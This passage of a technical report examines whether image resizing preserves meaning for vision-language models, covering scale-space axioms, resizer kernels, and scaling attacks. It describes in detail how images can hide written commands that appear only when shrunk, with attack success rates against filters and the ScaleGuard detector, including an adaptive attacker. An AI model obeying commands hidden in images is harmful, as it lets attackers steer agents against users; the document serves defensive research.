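Stretching the kernel reduces the overshoot but doesn't remove it, so the output can still be brighter than anything in the input. With the eight weights that Cakiroglu and colleagues used for halving, a single edge between 0 and 100 can produce a value of up to about 104.7. If the bright side is at 255, the software has to clip the overshoot, which makes the operation nonlinear.

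*Non-creation of local extrema and semi-group structure* explains that a kernel that never adds peaks or dips to a one-dimensional signal must have a single hump and no negative weights. These conditions rule out Lanczos as well as bicubic. Box averaging meets both but still fails the axiom, because it can add peaks and dips. For example, the row 30, 30, 30, 90, 0, 60, 60, 60 has one peak and one dip, but averaging each pixel with its two neighbours gives 30, 50, 40, 50, 40, 60, which has two of each.

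Box averaging obeys the semigroup property for repeated halving, but rounding can break it. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 1, 0, 0, and 0.5 rounds up to 1. Halving the row gives 0.5 and 0, which round to 1 and 0. Halving it again gives 0.5, which rounds to 1. Reducing the original row to a quarter in one step gives 0.25, which rounds to 0. The two copies therefore differ, though only by one brightness level, which nobody could see.

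Even a Gaussian loses the semigroup property when it is sampled at whole pixels. With a variance of 0.25, the sampled weights have a variance of about 0.215, so two such smoothings give 0.43, while sampling a single Gaussian with variance 0.5 gives 0.50. Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, found that sampled Gaussians perform very poorly at such fine scales but are accurate once σ exceeds about one pixel. The weights e^(−s) I_n(s) at a distance of n pixels, where s is the variance and I_n is a modified Bessel function, obey the semigroup property exactly on the grid.

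The axioms can therefore serve as a specification for digital data. *Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator* (2026) applies them to time series as conditions on the smoothing weights. For example, the weights must be symmetric and add up to 1, and combining the weights for two amounts of smoothing must give the weights for the total amount. A programmer could check a resizing library against the same conditions.

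### A scale space built from a camera

Shocher's unified theory of image scaling, from October 2026, drops some of the axioms to get a family of resizers that suits real photographs. In this theory, shrinking a photo should produce the picture the same camera would have taken zoomed out. The resizer undoes the camera's blur as far as possible, shrinks the scene, and then reapplies the blur.

Let H(ω) be the factor by which the camera's own blur multiplies each wave. Resizing to a fraction s of the original size multiplies it by H(ω/s)/H(ω). A second resize, by a fraction r, contributes H(ω/(rs))/H(ω/s) in the coordinates of the original image. The product of the two is

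H(ω/s)/H(ω) × H(ω/(rs))/H(ω/s) = H(ω/(rs))/H(ω),

which is the factor for going straight to the final size. The intermediate size cancels out, whatever the shape of the blur.

The usual anti-aliasing rule adds more blur when a photo is halved twice than when it is reduced to a quarter in one step. If a camera's blur is Gaussian with a variance of 1, halving the photo should bring the total blur to a variance of 4, measured in original pixels, so the resizer must add 3. A second halving should add another 3 in the new, larger pixels, which is 12 in original ones. The two steps add 15 in total, the same as the 16 − 1 that a single reduction to a quarter should add. The usual rule stretches the kernel without accounting for the blur already in the photo, so it adds 4 and then 16, or 20 in total, but only 16 in one step.

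Shocher's family keeps linearity, and it keeps shift invariance once the coordinates are adjusted for the new grid. It also keeps a modified form of composition in which resizing factors multiply, so resizing to a half twice is the same as resizing to a quarter once. This rule holds for any chain of reductions, but it fails for a reduction followed by an enlargement, because the enlargement can't restore the detail lost in the reduction.

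The theory drops scale invariance and non-enhancement, so its kernels need not be stretched copies of one shape and may have negative weights. Shocher does not insist on the Gaussian because no real camera has exactly Gaussian blur. A lens with a finite opening blocks every wave above some frequency, but a Gaussian never reaches zero. The difference is often tiny. For a blur of σ = 1 pixel, a Gaussian passes only 0.7 percent of the amplitude at the highest frequency the grid can hold.

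Shocher replaces the dropped axioms with two others. The first, exactness, requires that a reduced copy match what the zoomed-out camera would have captured, at every frequency that the camera recorded. The second requires enlarging to be the best possible reversal of shrinking, without inventing detail. Exactness fills a gap in the classical theory, which limits what smoothing can add but doesn't specify what a coarser copy must keep.

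Shocher proves that, under some technical conditions, resizers that compose for every ratio and every grid alignment must have this ratio form. The conditions also exclude kernels of finite width, such as bicubic and Lanczos.

### How much does the path matter?

Shocher tested existing libraries by shrinking 50 photographs from 2,047 pixels to 255, both directly and in five steps, and comparing the labels that two small image classifiers gave the two versions. The table shows how often the labels differed, averaged over three crops per photo.

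| Resizing method | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV3-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow, Lanczos | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Pillow, bicubic | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Pillow, bilinear | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| OpenCV, area averaging | 20.7% | 27.3% |
| OpenCV, bicubic | 28.7% | 38.7% |
| scikit-image, cubic with anti-aliasing | 34.0% | 44.0% |
| Shocher's kernels | 0% | 0% |

Random noise of the same size often changed at least as many labels. With OpenCV's area averaging, for instance, the noise changed 27.8 percent of ResNet-18's labels. The experiment shows that the path affects the pixels enough to change labels, but not that classifiers are especially sensitive to resizing. Shocher didn't measure accuracy, and kept pixel values unrounded throughout, whereas real software usually rounds them.

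The Pillow results also show that two axioms, composition and no overshoot, favor different filters. Bilinear weights are never negative, so bilinear resizing can't overshoot, but five bilinear steps changed about eight times as many labels as five Lanczos steps. Lanczos composes better because it is closer to the sinc function, which composes perfectly but overshoots at every sharp edge.

Shocher's theory has two limits that matter for vision-language models. First, it assumes that the original image has no aliasing. In a simulation where the lens let through detail up to three times finer than the sensor could record, the resizers still composed almost perfectly, but their quarter-size pictures were wrong by about 21 percent on average. Resizing by two different routes can therefore produce the same wrong picture. Second, people often send models screenshots, which no camera took. A developer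 can treat a screenshot as if it came from some standard camera, but then the exactness axiom no longer refers to anything real.

### From pixels to answers

The semigroup property has the most direct counterpart for answers. A model should give the same answer whether an image reached its final size in one resize or two:

f(T_b(T_a x), q) = f(T_ab x, q),

where a and b are now resizing factors, so they multiply. If the two routes produce identical pixels, a model with random sampling switched off has to give the same answer. The resizer alone can guarantee this, however unreliable the model is in other ways. It also removes the problem of small changes adding up over a chain of resizes, because the whole chain is equivalent to a single resize. But the pixels have to match exactly, and rounding alone can prevent that.

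Applied to a model's answers, scale invariance would mean that no image size is privileged. Schild and de Melo's enlargement test showed that current models perform better at some sizes than others. This is probably in part because their patches are a fixed number of pixels wide.

Lindeberg's 2026 paper describes how a vision system could avoid this. If an image becomes S times larger, its smoothed versions match those of the original when the amount of smoothing grows by S²:

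L′(Sx; S²s) = L(x; s).

Smoothing the original with variance 4 corresponds to smoothing a copy twice the size with variance 16. This is covariance rather than invariance, because any single filter responds differently to the two copies. The system finds a match only if it has filters of many sizes and compares the right pair. Lindeberg writes about neurons in the first visual area of the brain and makes no claim about later stages, let alone about answers in words.

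Non-enhancement corresponds to the rule against reporting new text in a smaller copy of an image, and Shocher's exactness axiom corresponds to the requirement that answers stay specific when the detail survives.

Linearity has no sensible counterpart for answers. If one photo shows a speed limit of 30 and another a limit of 80, the right answer for a blend of the two isn't 55. Without linearity, the derivation of the Gaussian doesn't carry over, because it begins with convolution, which depends on linearity. Unlike the axioms for pixels, which single out one kernel, the versions for answers don't single out one model, so someone has to check them for each model.

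### Smoothing can reveal hidden text

The main objection to using these axioms is that an image's meaning can change while all of them hold. Suppose a grey picture has a brightness of 100. A hidden message in broad letters adds 10 inside the letters and subtracts 10 outside. A fine texture laid over the message rises and falls by 60 and repeats every 4 pixels. At full size the texture is six times as strong as the message, and a reader would probably see only texture.

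Gaussian smoothing with σ = 2 multiplies the texture by 0.007, which reduces it from 60 to about 0.4. If the letters form a pattern that repeats every 64 pixels, the message keeps 98 percent of its strength and falls from 10 to 9.8. The message is now about 23 times as strong as the texture, and anyone can read it. Smoothing made no peak brighter or dip darker. In the sense of the axioms, nothing new appeared, because the message was already in the image.

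Because the smoother is linear, the smoothed picture is the sum of the smoothed message and the smoothed texture. When smoothing removes the texture, the result is the same as smoothing the message on a plain background. A linear smoother could therefore keep masked text hidden only by also erasing the same text where nothing masked it.

Scale-space theorists never claimed otherwise, and Lindeberg's 2013 account lists among the theory's basic assumptions that real objects may look different at different scales. A crowd looks like a texture from far away and like individual faces up close, and a scale space is useful partly because it brings out both. In the axioms, "new structure" means a brighter peak or a darker dip, but users worry about new words, and the attack by Zhao, Ji and colleagues exploits this difference.

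### Would a nonlinear scale space help?

One possible reply is to give up linearity for pixels too. *A Viscosity Semigroup Framework for Stable Image Reconstruction* (2026) sets out axioms by Alvarez, Guichard, Lions and Morel that don't require it. They keep the semigroup property and add locality, which means that the change at a point depends only on its surroundings. They also require smoothing to preserve order, so an image that is nowhere brighter than another must remain so afterwards. Bicubic resizing fails this requirement as well. The row 0, 100, 100, 100 is nowhere brighter than a row of four 100s, but resizing gives 106.25 for the first and 100 for the second.

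With some further conditions, these axioms lead to an evolution equation that resembles the diffusion equation but may be nonlinear. Bellaard, Sakata and colleagues (2024) describe several examples in *PDE-CNNs*. Dilation spreads the brightest values outward, and erosion spreads the darkest. Another family, mean curvature flow, smooths the outlines of shapes. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood, can approximate this flow.

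None of these operations hides the message in the grey picture. Inside the letters the brightness ranges from 50 to 170, and outside them from 30 to 150. Dilation over a few pixels gives 170 inside and 150 outside. Erosion gives 50 and 30, and a median filter gives roughly 110 and 90. All three remove the texture and leave the letters 20 levels brighter than their surroundings.

A nonlinear smoother could in principle keep letters hidden at every size by lowering their contrast wherever a strong texture covered them. But its designer would need a model of what people notice, which the axioms don't provide. The smoother would also hide pictures from moderation systems.

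### Asking the model to report the coarse content

A better reply is to require the model's answer for the full-size image to include the coarse content, as suggested earlier for hybrid images, so that shrinking the image would reveal nothing new.

Repeated halving can enforce this for any model whose output doesn't vary between runs. Let R(x) be the set of words that the model reads in image x, and let H be one fixed way of halving an image. The system reads the image, its half-size copy, its quarter-size copy and so on down to some minimum size, and combines the results:

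C(x) = R(x) ∪ R(Hx) ∪ R(HHx) ∪ …

If a user halves the image first, the system starts one step later in the same sequence, so C(Hx) ⊆ C(x), meaning that any word the system finds in the smaller copy it also finds in the larger one. The proof holds for any kernel, even with rounding, because applying the same step m times and then n times is always the same as applying it m + n times.

The guarantee covers only copies produced by the same halving step, so it doesn't cover a picture that a chat app has shrunk to 70 percent. Covering every ratio would require a resizer that composes at every ratio, which is the practical reason to want the semigroup property.

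Combining answers also preserves errors, since a word that the model hallucinates in one small copy goes into the final set. The method works for lists of words or objects but not for counts, because a model that counts 30 stripes at one size and 15 at another can't report both as the number of stripes. Even if the model now mentions the message every time, so that its answers agree, the model view still contains text that the user can't see, because a person looking at the full-size picture sees only texture.

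### Which parts of a system can the axioms govern?

The axioms apply most fully to the resizer. A provider could choose a kernel without negative weights, specify the arithmetic and rounding, and publish which chains of resizes give identical pixels. Anyone could then check those properties without running the model.

The first filters of a vision encoder could also satisfy the scale-space axioms. Lindeberg (2017), in *Discrete approximations of the affine Gaussian derivative model for visual receptive fields*, constructs 3 × 3 pixel kernels that preserve scale-space properties on the grid, and proposes them as the first layers of deep networks. But later layers aren't guaranteed to preserve these properties. In the other 2017 paper, Lindeberg notes that the stages after a linear first stage can be nonlinear. Cutting the image into fixed patches also breaks shift invariance, because a shift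 of a few pixels changes what each patch contains.

The axioms supply the form of a requirement for the language model and its answers, but no way to meet it. The model should give the same answer whether an image reaches its final size in one resize or two, and it should find no new words in a smaller copy. Both requirements are precise enough to test. The axioms don't cover what a person can see in the presentation view, which only tests with people can measure.

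## Do anti-aliasing filters keep the meaning stable?

Developers can filter each image before the model receives it to defend against images that look different when shrunk. Filters work well against aliasing images, in which a few heavily weighted pixels determine what the small copy shows, but do almost nothing against masked images, whose hidden content is already present at full size.

### Making every pixel count

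An anti-aliased resizer widens its kernel as the shrink factor grows. If w(x) is the weight that the original kernel gives to a pixel at distance x, and β is the shrink factor, the widened kernel is

w_β(x) = w(x/β) / Σⱼ w((x − j)/β),

where j runs over all whole numbers. The top of the fraction stretches the curve by a factor of β, and the bottom makes the weights add up to one. A bicubic kernel normally spans 4 input pixels, so at a factor of 8 it should span 32.

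Some libraries leave the kernel 4 pixels wide when they shrink an image. Suppose one of them shrinks a row of 512 pixels to 64. Each output pixel is centered on a block of eight input pixels, but the kernel covers only the third to the sixth. The resizer ignores the other four in each block, or 256 of the 512 pixels in the row. It does the same vertically, so only 16 of the 64 pixels in each eight-by-eight block can affect the smaller image.

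A white line one pixel wide on a black background shows the effect. If the line falls in the first column of its block, it vanishes. If it falls in the fourth, it gets a weight of 9/16 and has a brightness of about 143 out of 255. Area averaging gives each of the eight columns a weight of 1/8, so the line becomes the same dark grey, about 32, wherever it falls.

Odd shrink factors are worse for a fixed-width kernel. At a factor of 9, bilinear and bicubic kernels use only one of every nine pixels along the row, as nearest neighbour does. Quiring and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause this by choosing the image size.

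### Same name, different filter

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries to see which of them stretch their kernels, and found these widths, in input pixels:

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not available | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

When shrinking an image by a factor of 8, Pillow's "bilinear" resize uses 16 pixels along each row, while OpenCV's uses 2. These figures are for old versions, but Shocher found in October 2026 that OpenCV's bicubic resize still used a fixed-width filter.

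The same difference once distorted research on image generators. Researchers often score a generator with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares features that a neural network extracts from real and generated pictures. That network takes 299-pixel images, so the software has to resize the pictures first. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the popular PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of the score used fixed-width bilinear kernels. These kernels made hair and glasses in portraits noisy and changed the extracted features.

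When Parmar and colleagues shrank a picture of a circle by a factor of 8, resizers with a fixed-width kernel left artefacts much like those of nearest-neighbour resizing, and Pillow's resizer did not. TensorFlow 2 already had an anti-aliasing option, but the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) calculation did not use it. They released a replacement called Clean-FID, which uses a bicubic kernel that widens with the shrink factor.

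For scale consistency, a declared resampling set therefore has to name the library, the version and the anti-aliasing setting, not just "bicubic".

### How well do filters stop aliasing images?

A widened kernel doesn't keep an embedded picture out of the small copy. When Quiring and colleagues attacked Pillow's bilinear resizer, the small copy still got the attacker's label in 87 percent of cases. The attack failed only because people always noticed the embedded picture at full size. That visibility protects a user who looks at the image before sending it, but not an agent that collects images from web pages on its own.

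The researchers then tried to get around the defence using 120 pairs of pictures with shrink factors between 4 and 5. They let the attack change two pixels freely under each kernel and the rest by at most 10 brightness levels. With so few visible changes allowed, the attack never succeeded against Pillow's bilinear resizer and produced the target label for only one pair against bicubic.

Area averaging was also robust. Two attacks designed for it always produced the target picture in the small copy, but they largely overwrote the original. Even when the researchers paired each target with the most similar original they could find, the target was visible in the full-size image in all 100 of the best pairs. They recommend area averaging wherever its slight blur does no harm.

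Faint traces of the embedded picture can survive area averaging and lead to a wrong label. To remove them, Quiring and colleagues designed a selective median filter. It replaces each pixel the resizer will use with the median of its neighbourhood, excluding any other pixels the resizer will use. A variant that needs less computation uses a random neighbour instead of the median.

Both filters blocked every attack in the first test. With the median filter, the classifier gave the original picture's label for at least 99.6 percent of the attack images and still labelled at least 98.9 percent of ordinary images correctly. The random filter was less accurate, at 88 to 98 percent for both kinds of image. An attacker had to change about 40 percent of the pixels in each neighbourhood to defeat the median filter, and changing even 20 percent left obvious marks.

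### Smaller changes still get through

These tests all hid one whole picture inside another, but an attacker may need to hide much less. An adversarial example is an image with slight changes computed to make a particular model give a wrong answer. The 2022 version of *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* combined the two ideas by hiding such changes in the pixels that most affect the resized image.

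The researchers used 672-pixel images, which OpenCV's bilinear resizer shrank to 224 pixels for a classifier. They allowed one standard attack 20,000 queries per image. The limit on how much the attack could change an image was the same in each condition, after adjusting for resolution.

| Where the attacker makes the changes | Success |
|---|---|
| In the small image, with no resizer involved | 53% |
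| In the large image, with no defence | 90% |
| In the large image, with the median filter | 67% |

The median filter made the attack harder, but the attacker still did better with the resizer and filter in place than against the classifier alone. This is because a slight change requires only a small shift in the median, which the attacker can make by altering the few pixels whose values lie between the current median and the desired one. Swapping a cat for a dog requires a much larger shift.

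Four of the five defences in the study had this weakness, including three detectors from other researchers. The exception was the random filter, which on average is equivalent to area averaging and so leaves no pixels with extra influence for an attacker to target. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* therefore advises developers to use a resizer that is robust by design instead of adding a filter in front of a weak one. Switching resizers may require changing libraries or even retraining the model, which helps explain why developers prefer add-ons.

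Anti-aliasing has some value, since a good resizer in the study removed the extra help that aliasing gave the attack. But the attack on the small image succeeded 53 percent of the time with no resizer, and a better resizing kernel can't reduce that rate. The experiments used image classifiers, so the size of the effect in vision-language models is unknown.

### Looking for traces of the attack

A provider may also want to detect when someone sends manipulated images. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) used the fact that an aliasing attack changes pixels at regular intervals, at the positions the resizer samples. These changes produce sharp peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, and a defender who knows the output size can calculate where the peaks should be.

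On a test with equal numbers of attack images and ordinary photos, checking the position of the peaks classified every image correctly. When the attack altered only a small corner of the picture, the best method's accuracy fell to about 90 percent. An attacker who knew about the frequency check could evade it. Checks that compared pixel values, for example before and after cleaning the image with a median filter, were more robust, so the researchers recommend using both kinds of check.

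A masked image would probably pass the frequency check. Its hidden content is a broad pattern that almost any resizer will keep, so its maker doesn't need to place changes where the resizer samples.

### Masked text survives the filters

In November 2026, Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested five filters on masked images like those described earlier, which reveal a written command when software shrinks them from 512 to 64 pixels. They made 100 images from ten commands and ten background scenes, showed them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and defined success as before.

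| Filter | Successful attacks out of 100 | Of the 68 original successes, still successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 68 |
| Area resampling | 67 | 65 |
| Median over 3 × 3 pixels | 67 | 64 |
| JPEG compression, then area resampling | 69 | 65 |
| Gaussian low-pass, σ = 1 pixel | 67 | 64 |
| Random masking, majority of five versions | 68 | 64 |

None of the filters made a measurable difference. Each stopped three or four attacks, but two to four others that had failed without it now succeeded, so the filters mostly changed the outcome of borderline cases.

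Averaging removes the camouflage and keeps the letters, as it does in the grey picture with a hidden message. Area resampling from 512 to 64 pixels cancels a texture that repeats every 4 pixels, but broad letters in a pattern that repeats every 64 pixels keep 97 percent of their contrast.

The other filters are too mild to remove the letters. The finest pattern that a 64-pixel copy can show repeats about every 16 pixels in the original, and a Gaussian with σ = 1 preserves 93 percent of that pattern's strength. A 3 × 3 median and moderate JPEG compression also affect mainly small details. Random masking covers parts of the picture, but a large letter is usually recognisable with pieces missing.

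A stronger filter would suppress the 64-pixel letter pattern, but it would also remove too much ordinary text. Cutting the pattern to a tenth of its strength takes a Gaussian with σ of about 22 pixels, which would erase every ordinary letter of the same size or smaller.

The experiment tested only one model, a fairly old one from the same family as the model that helped select training examples for the image generator. It also shrank images only from 512 to 64 pixels. But the explanation doesn't depend on the model, so other models would probably show the same pattern whenever they can read the small copy.

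Filters can't keep visible content from disappearing either. Cakiroglu and colleagues note that area averaging at whole-number ratios is the same as Pillow's box filter, which has exact collisions at every ratio they could reconstruct, so certified pairs remain possible. Anti-aliasing ensures that the small copy is a fair average of the large one, but the small copy can still have a different meaning.

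### Comparing several copies

Software can instead check whether an image's content differs between sizes. Zeeshan and Satti had listed such checks as a defence worth investigating, and ScaleGuard, the detector by Zhao, Ji and colleagues mentioned earlier, is one. It looks for text that is missing from the 512-pixel image but appears consistently in nine smaller copies, made at 256, 128 and 64 pixels with area, bicubic and Lanczos kernels. It therefore needs ten readings per picture.

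The researchers set ScaleGuard's thresholds on 30 attack images and 30 matching clean images, then tested it on 70 of each. It rejected 28 attack images and no clean ones. Successful attacks fell from 43 to 17.

They also tested an attacker who knew how ScaleGuard worked. They retrained the image generator using eight images that had evaded the defense, then tested the results on 40 attack images and 40 clean ones. They then rescored both tests with a stricter judge, which required the model to report the exact command.

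| Test | Judge | Success without ScaleGuard | Success with ScaleGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, 70 images | Original | 61.4% | 24.3% |
| After one round of adaptation, 40 images | Original | 42.5% | 15.0% |
| Original attack, 70 images | Strict | 15.7% | 5.7% |
| After one round of adaptation, 40 images | Strict | 17.5% | 7.5% |

ScaleGuard stopped between 57 and 65 percent of the otherwise successful attacks in each of the four rows. The last row is weak evidence because successes fell only from seven to three, which could easily be chance. The strict scores also show that in most of the original "successes" the model recovered only part of the command or reworded it. A partial command may still do harm, but it is less likely to make an agent do exactly what the attacker wants.

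The new images were weaker to begin with, perhaps because making a command harder to detect also makes it harder to read, so the 15 percent figure doesn't mean that ScaleGuard got better after the attacker adapted. The attack also used only one round of training on eight images. A determined attacker could repeat the process many times, so ScaleGuard probably protects less than this test suggests.

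ScaleGuard missed many attacks even though one of its nine copies used the same size and kernel as the attack. Its consistency requirement may explain this. A command that is legible only at 64 pixels can appear in at most three of the nine copies, and the rest may outweigh them. A provider that knows its own resizer could avoid this problem by comparing the original with the exact copy its model will receive.

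The rate of false alarms is also uncertain, since zero rejections out of 70 clean images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent. Zhao, Ji and colleagues call for a broader test on clean images. Photos of signs and documents would be a good place to start, because a model may misread blurred writing in the small copies and report words that aren't there.

### Safeguards outside the resizer

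Another approach is to accept that the model will sometimes read hostile text and to limit the consequences. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested this on injected images that weren't designed around scaling. Without a defence, the attacks made three models call a tool in 47, 47 and 85 percent of cases. In the most reliable defence, a separate model, GPT-5-mini, first extracted all the text from the image, and the main model received that text with the image and the user's request. The best version cut the rates to 21, 6 and 5 percent, though the researchers didn't test attackers who adapted to the defence. Against scaling attacks, the extracting model would have to read the same reduced copy as the main model, or it could miss the hidden text.

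Trail of Bits warns developers against simply searching for the least vulnerable resizing algorithm, and recommends avoiding shrinking by limiting the size of uploads. This works if the limit matches the model's input size. If the model shrinks every picture to 896 pixels, a higher upload limit doesn't help. A limit that low would reject most phone photos, so users would have to shrink them first, but they could at least look at the result before sending it.

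Trail of Bits says that a service that does shrink images should always show the user the copy the model receives, including in command-line tools and APIs. A preview reveals both aliasing and masked images if it is the exact copy and the user can see it clearly. But someone has to look at it, and nobody checks every image that a browsing agent processes.

According to Trail of Bits, the strongest defence is to require the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This also covers visible injections, which no resizer can stop. But confirmation protects only against unwanted actions, so it doesn't help if shrinking a receipt leads the model to report the wrong total.

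## Can a network be built or trained to answer consistently across sizes?

Filters, detectors and previews leave the model unchanged. Researchers have also tried to change the network so that it responds the same way to altered copies of a picture. Most of this work is on image classification, and much of it deals with changes other than resizing the picture, such as shifting it sideways by a pixel or having an object take up more of the frame.

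### Blurring inside the network

Many image networks compute a grid of features, keep every second value in each direction, and repeat this several times. Discarding values this way can cause aliasing inside the network, just as it does in a resizer. The standard remedy is to blur the features before discarding any, which Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, trace to work that includes Zhang's from 2019. This remedy is meant to keep the network's output consistent when an image is shifted, not when it is resampled.

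Suppose a row of features is 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the network keeps only the first, third, fifth and seventh. The 4 is lost. If the picture moves one place to the right, the 4 lands in the fifth position and is kept. Blurring first with the weights ¼, ½, ¼ gives 0, 1, 1, 0 before the shift and 0, 0, 2, 0 after it. Both rows now have the same total, but they still differ, so this blur reduces the network's sensitivity to shifts without eliminating it.

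Vision transformers discard samples less often, but they discard many at once at the start. Cutting an image into 16-pixel patches is equivalent to running a set of filters over it and keeping one result in 16 in each direction. A single blur strong enough to prevent aliasing at that step would remove most of the fine detail.

### An alias-free vision transformer

Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt an existing vision transformer, XCiT, so that shifting a picture moves the features by the same distance and doesn't change the final label. They wanted this to work even for shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

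Their patch embedding reaches the 16-pixel patch size through several smaller reductions. Before each one, the network removes the frequencies that are too high for the next grid to represent. The layers before each reduction can therefore still use fine detail.

The activation functions need a separate fix. They change each feature value on its own, which adds detail too fine for the grid to represent. The network interpolates the features onto a finer grid, applies the activation there, filters out the excess detail and returns to the original grid.

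Ordinary attention compares every token with every other token and passes the results through a nonlinear function, which doesn't preserve shifts smaller than a token. XCiT instead compares channels, where a channel is one feature measured at every position. For channels Kᵢ and Qⱼ, it computes

Aᵢⱼ = Σₙ Kᵢ(n) Qⱼ(n),

where n runs over all positions. If the channels are 1, 2, 0, 0 and 3, 1, 0, 0, the sum is 3 + 2 = 5. Moving both one place to the right gives 0, 1, 2, 0 and 0, 3, 1, 0, and the sum is still 5. The same holds for fractional shifts, because a shift changes the phases of both Fourier transforms equally and the changes cancel. The network uses these sums to decide how to mix its channels, and the mixture moves with the picture.

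Michaeli and Soudry also removed the position encodings and normalised all the tokens in a layer with one shared variance. They trained the resulting network on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The last column below gives accuracy under the most harmful of the shifts up to 3 pixels, taken in half-pixel steps.

| Model | Accuracy | Same label after a whole-pixel shift | Same label after a half-pixel shift | Accuracy, worst shift |
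|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 52.9% |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.5% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% |

The alias-free network became much more consistent with almost no loss of accuracy, though training the small version took 487 hours instead of 69. These shifts wrap around, so pixels that leave on one side return on the other, which doesn't happen with a real camera. With more realistic shifts, the network still did better than the other models tested, but the theory no longer guarantees consistency.

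The result is only partly relevant to resampling. Libraries that align their grids differently produce copies offset by a fraction of a pixel, which should have little effect on a network like this. But even without aliasing, doubling an image's size makes each 16-pixel patch cover half as much of the scene in each direction. *Vision encoders should be image size agnostic and task driven* (2025) warns that a large change in size after training can give the layer that reads the patches a kind of input it rarely received before.

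### A network with a scale space inside

In *Deep Scale-spaces*, Worrall and Welling (2019) designed a network whose features change in a known way when software resamples the whole image by blurring and shrinking it. Because shrinking can't be undone, they based the design on the semigroup property from scale-space theory rather than on the mathematics of reversible changes such as rotation.

The network first makes a stack of increasingly blurred copies, f₀ to f₃, which correspond to shrinking the image by factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8. It then applies a learned filter ψ at every level k:

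output at level k, position z = Σ_ℓ Σ_y ψ_ℓ(y) f_(k+ℓ)(2ᵏy + z).

The filter uses the same weights at every level, but the pixels they multiply are further apart at blurrier levels. At level 0 the filter reads neighbouring pixels, and at level 2, pixels four apart. The index ℓ lets the filter read blurrier levels too.

If the image shrinks to half its size, the features move by one level, so levels 0, 1 and 2 of the small copy match levels 1, 2 and 3 of the original. Level 3 of the small copy should match level 4 of the original, but the stack stops at 3. In a test with eight levels, Worrall and Welling found that the mismatch averaged less than 1 percent until the filters reached the end of the stack, where it grew sharply. The networks had random weights, so the test checked the design rather than a trained model.

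The design also raised accuracy at detecting tumours in Patch Camelyon, a set of tissue images, from 87.0 to 88.1 percent. On Cityscapes, where the task is to label every part of a street scene, the score rose from 49.99 to 63.53, or to 64.78 when the levels didn't interact. The Cityscapes gain probably overstates the benefit, because Worrall and Welling lacked the computing resources for a larger baseline, and they acknowledge that other researchers have done better.

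Neither score measures how often a label changes when the image is resized. The experiments used only scale factors that were powers of two, and the theory assumes a Gaussian blur before shrinking. A chat app that shrinks a photo to 70 percent with a bicubic kernel meets neither condition.

### Why the proof needs infinitely many channels

*Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (Lindeberg, 2020) proved a stronger result for a different design. The proof covers an image scaled by any factor, but the experiments changed the size of an object within a fixed frame.

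Each filter in the network smooths its input with a Gaussian of width σ and combines the slopes and curvatures of the result, L:

C₀ + C_x σL_x + C_y σL_y + ½(C_xx σ²L_xx + 2C_xy σ²L_xy + C_yy σ²L_yy).

The network learns only the numbers C. The factors of σ make the filter respond equally to the same pattern at different sizes. For example, if brightness rises by 10 levels per pixel along a long ramp, the slope term σL_x is 20 when σ = 2. Doubling the picture's size reduces the rise to 5 levels per pixel, but a filter with σ = 4 still gives 20.

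Each later layer's σ is a fixed multiple of σ₀, the first layer's σ. If the picture and every σ become S times larger, every layer gives the same values at matching points. The activation functions preserve this match because they act on each value separately.

S isn't known in advance, so the network runs several copies of itself with the same learned weights but different values of σ₀. Lindeberg calls these copies scale channels. At each point, the network takes the largest response from any channel. Suppose the channels with σ₀ = 1, 2 and 4 give responses of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. When the picture doubles in size, the same responses appear in the channels with σ₀ = 2, 4 and 8, and the largest is still 0.9.

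This works for every amount of stretching only if there are infinitely many channels. If the channels stopped at 4 and the largest response was in that last channel, doubling the picture would move the response beyond it. The match is also exact only when S equals the ratio between two channels. Lindeberg spaced the channels by a factor of √2, so when a picture is enlarged by a factor of 1.2, the right response falls between channels and the network can only approximate it.

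The proof holds only for continuous images. A pixel grid can't accurately represent a Gaussian much narrower than a pixel, so the finest channels don't behave as they do in the theory. The theory also treats a change of size as a stretch that loses nothing, but shrinking a real image removes fine detail, and the channels that responded to that detail then have nothing to match. Lindeberg notes that a practical system may need extra mechanisms for detail that is present at one size and missing at another, and leaves them to future work. This gap is serious for scale consistency because the difficult cases are those where some detail has been lost.

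Within these limits the design works well. Lindeberg trained an eight-channel network on handwritten digits of one size in a 112-pixel frame, then tested it on digits from half to eight times that size. It remained accurate from about 0.7 to 5.7 times the training size, while a single-channel network did very poorly far from its training size. The smallest digits were too fine for the pixel grid, and parts of the largest ones fell outside the frame. *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (Perzanowski and Lindeberg, 2024) reports fairly good results on small pictures of clothes, animals and vehicles, though a page of text is a much harder test.

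### Bringing objects to a standard size

A network could use a canonicalizer, a module that estimates how far the input differs from a standard form and undoes the difference, instead of handling every size. Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*, built one for objects that change size while the rest of the picture stays the same, so it targets object size rather than resampling.

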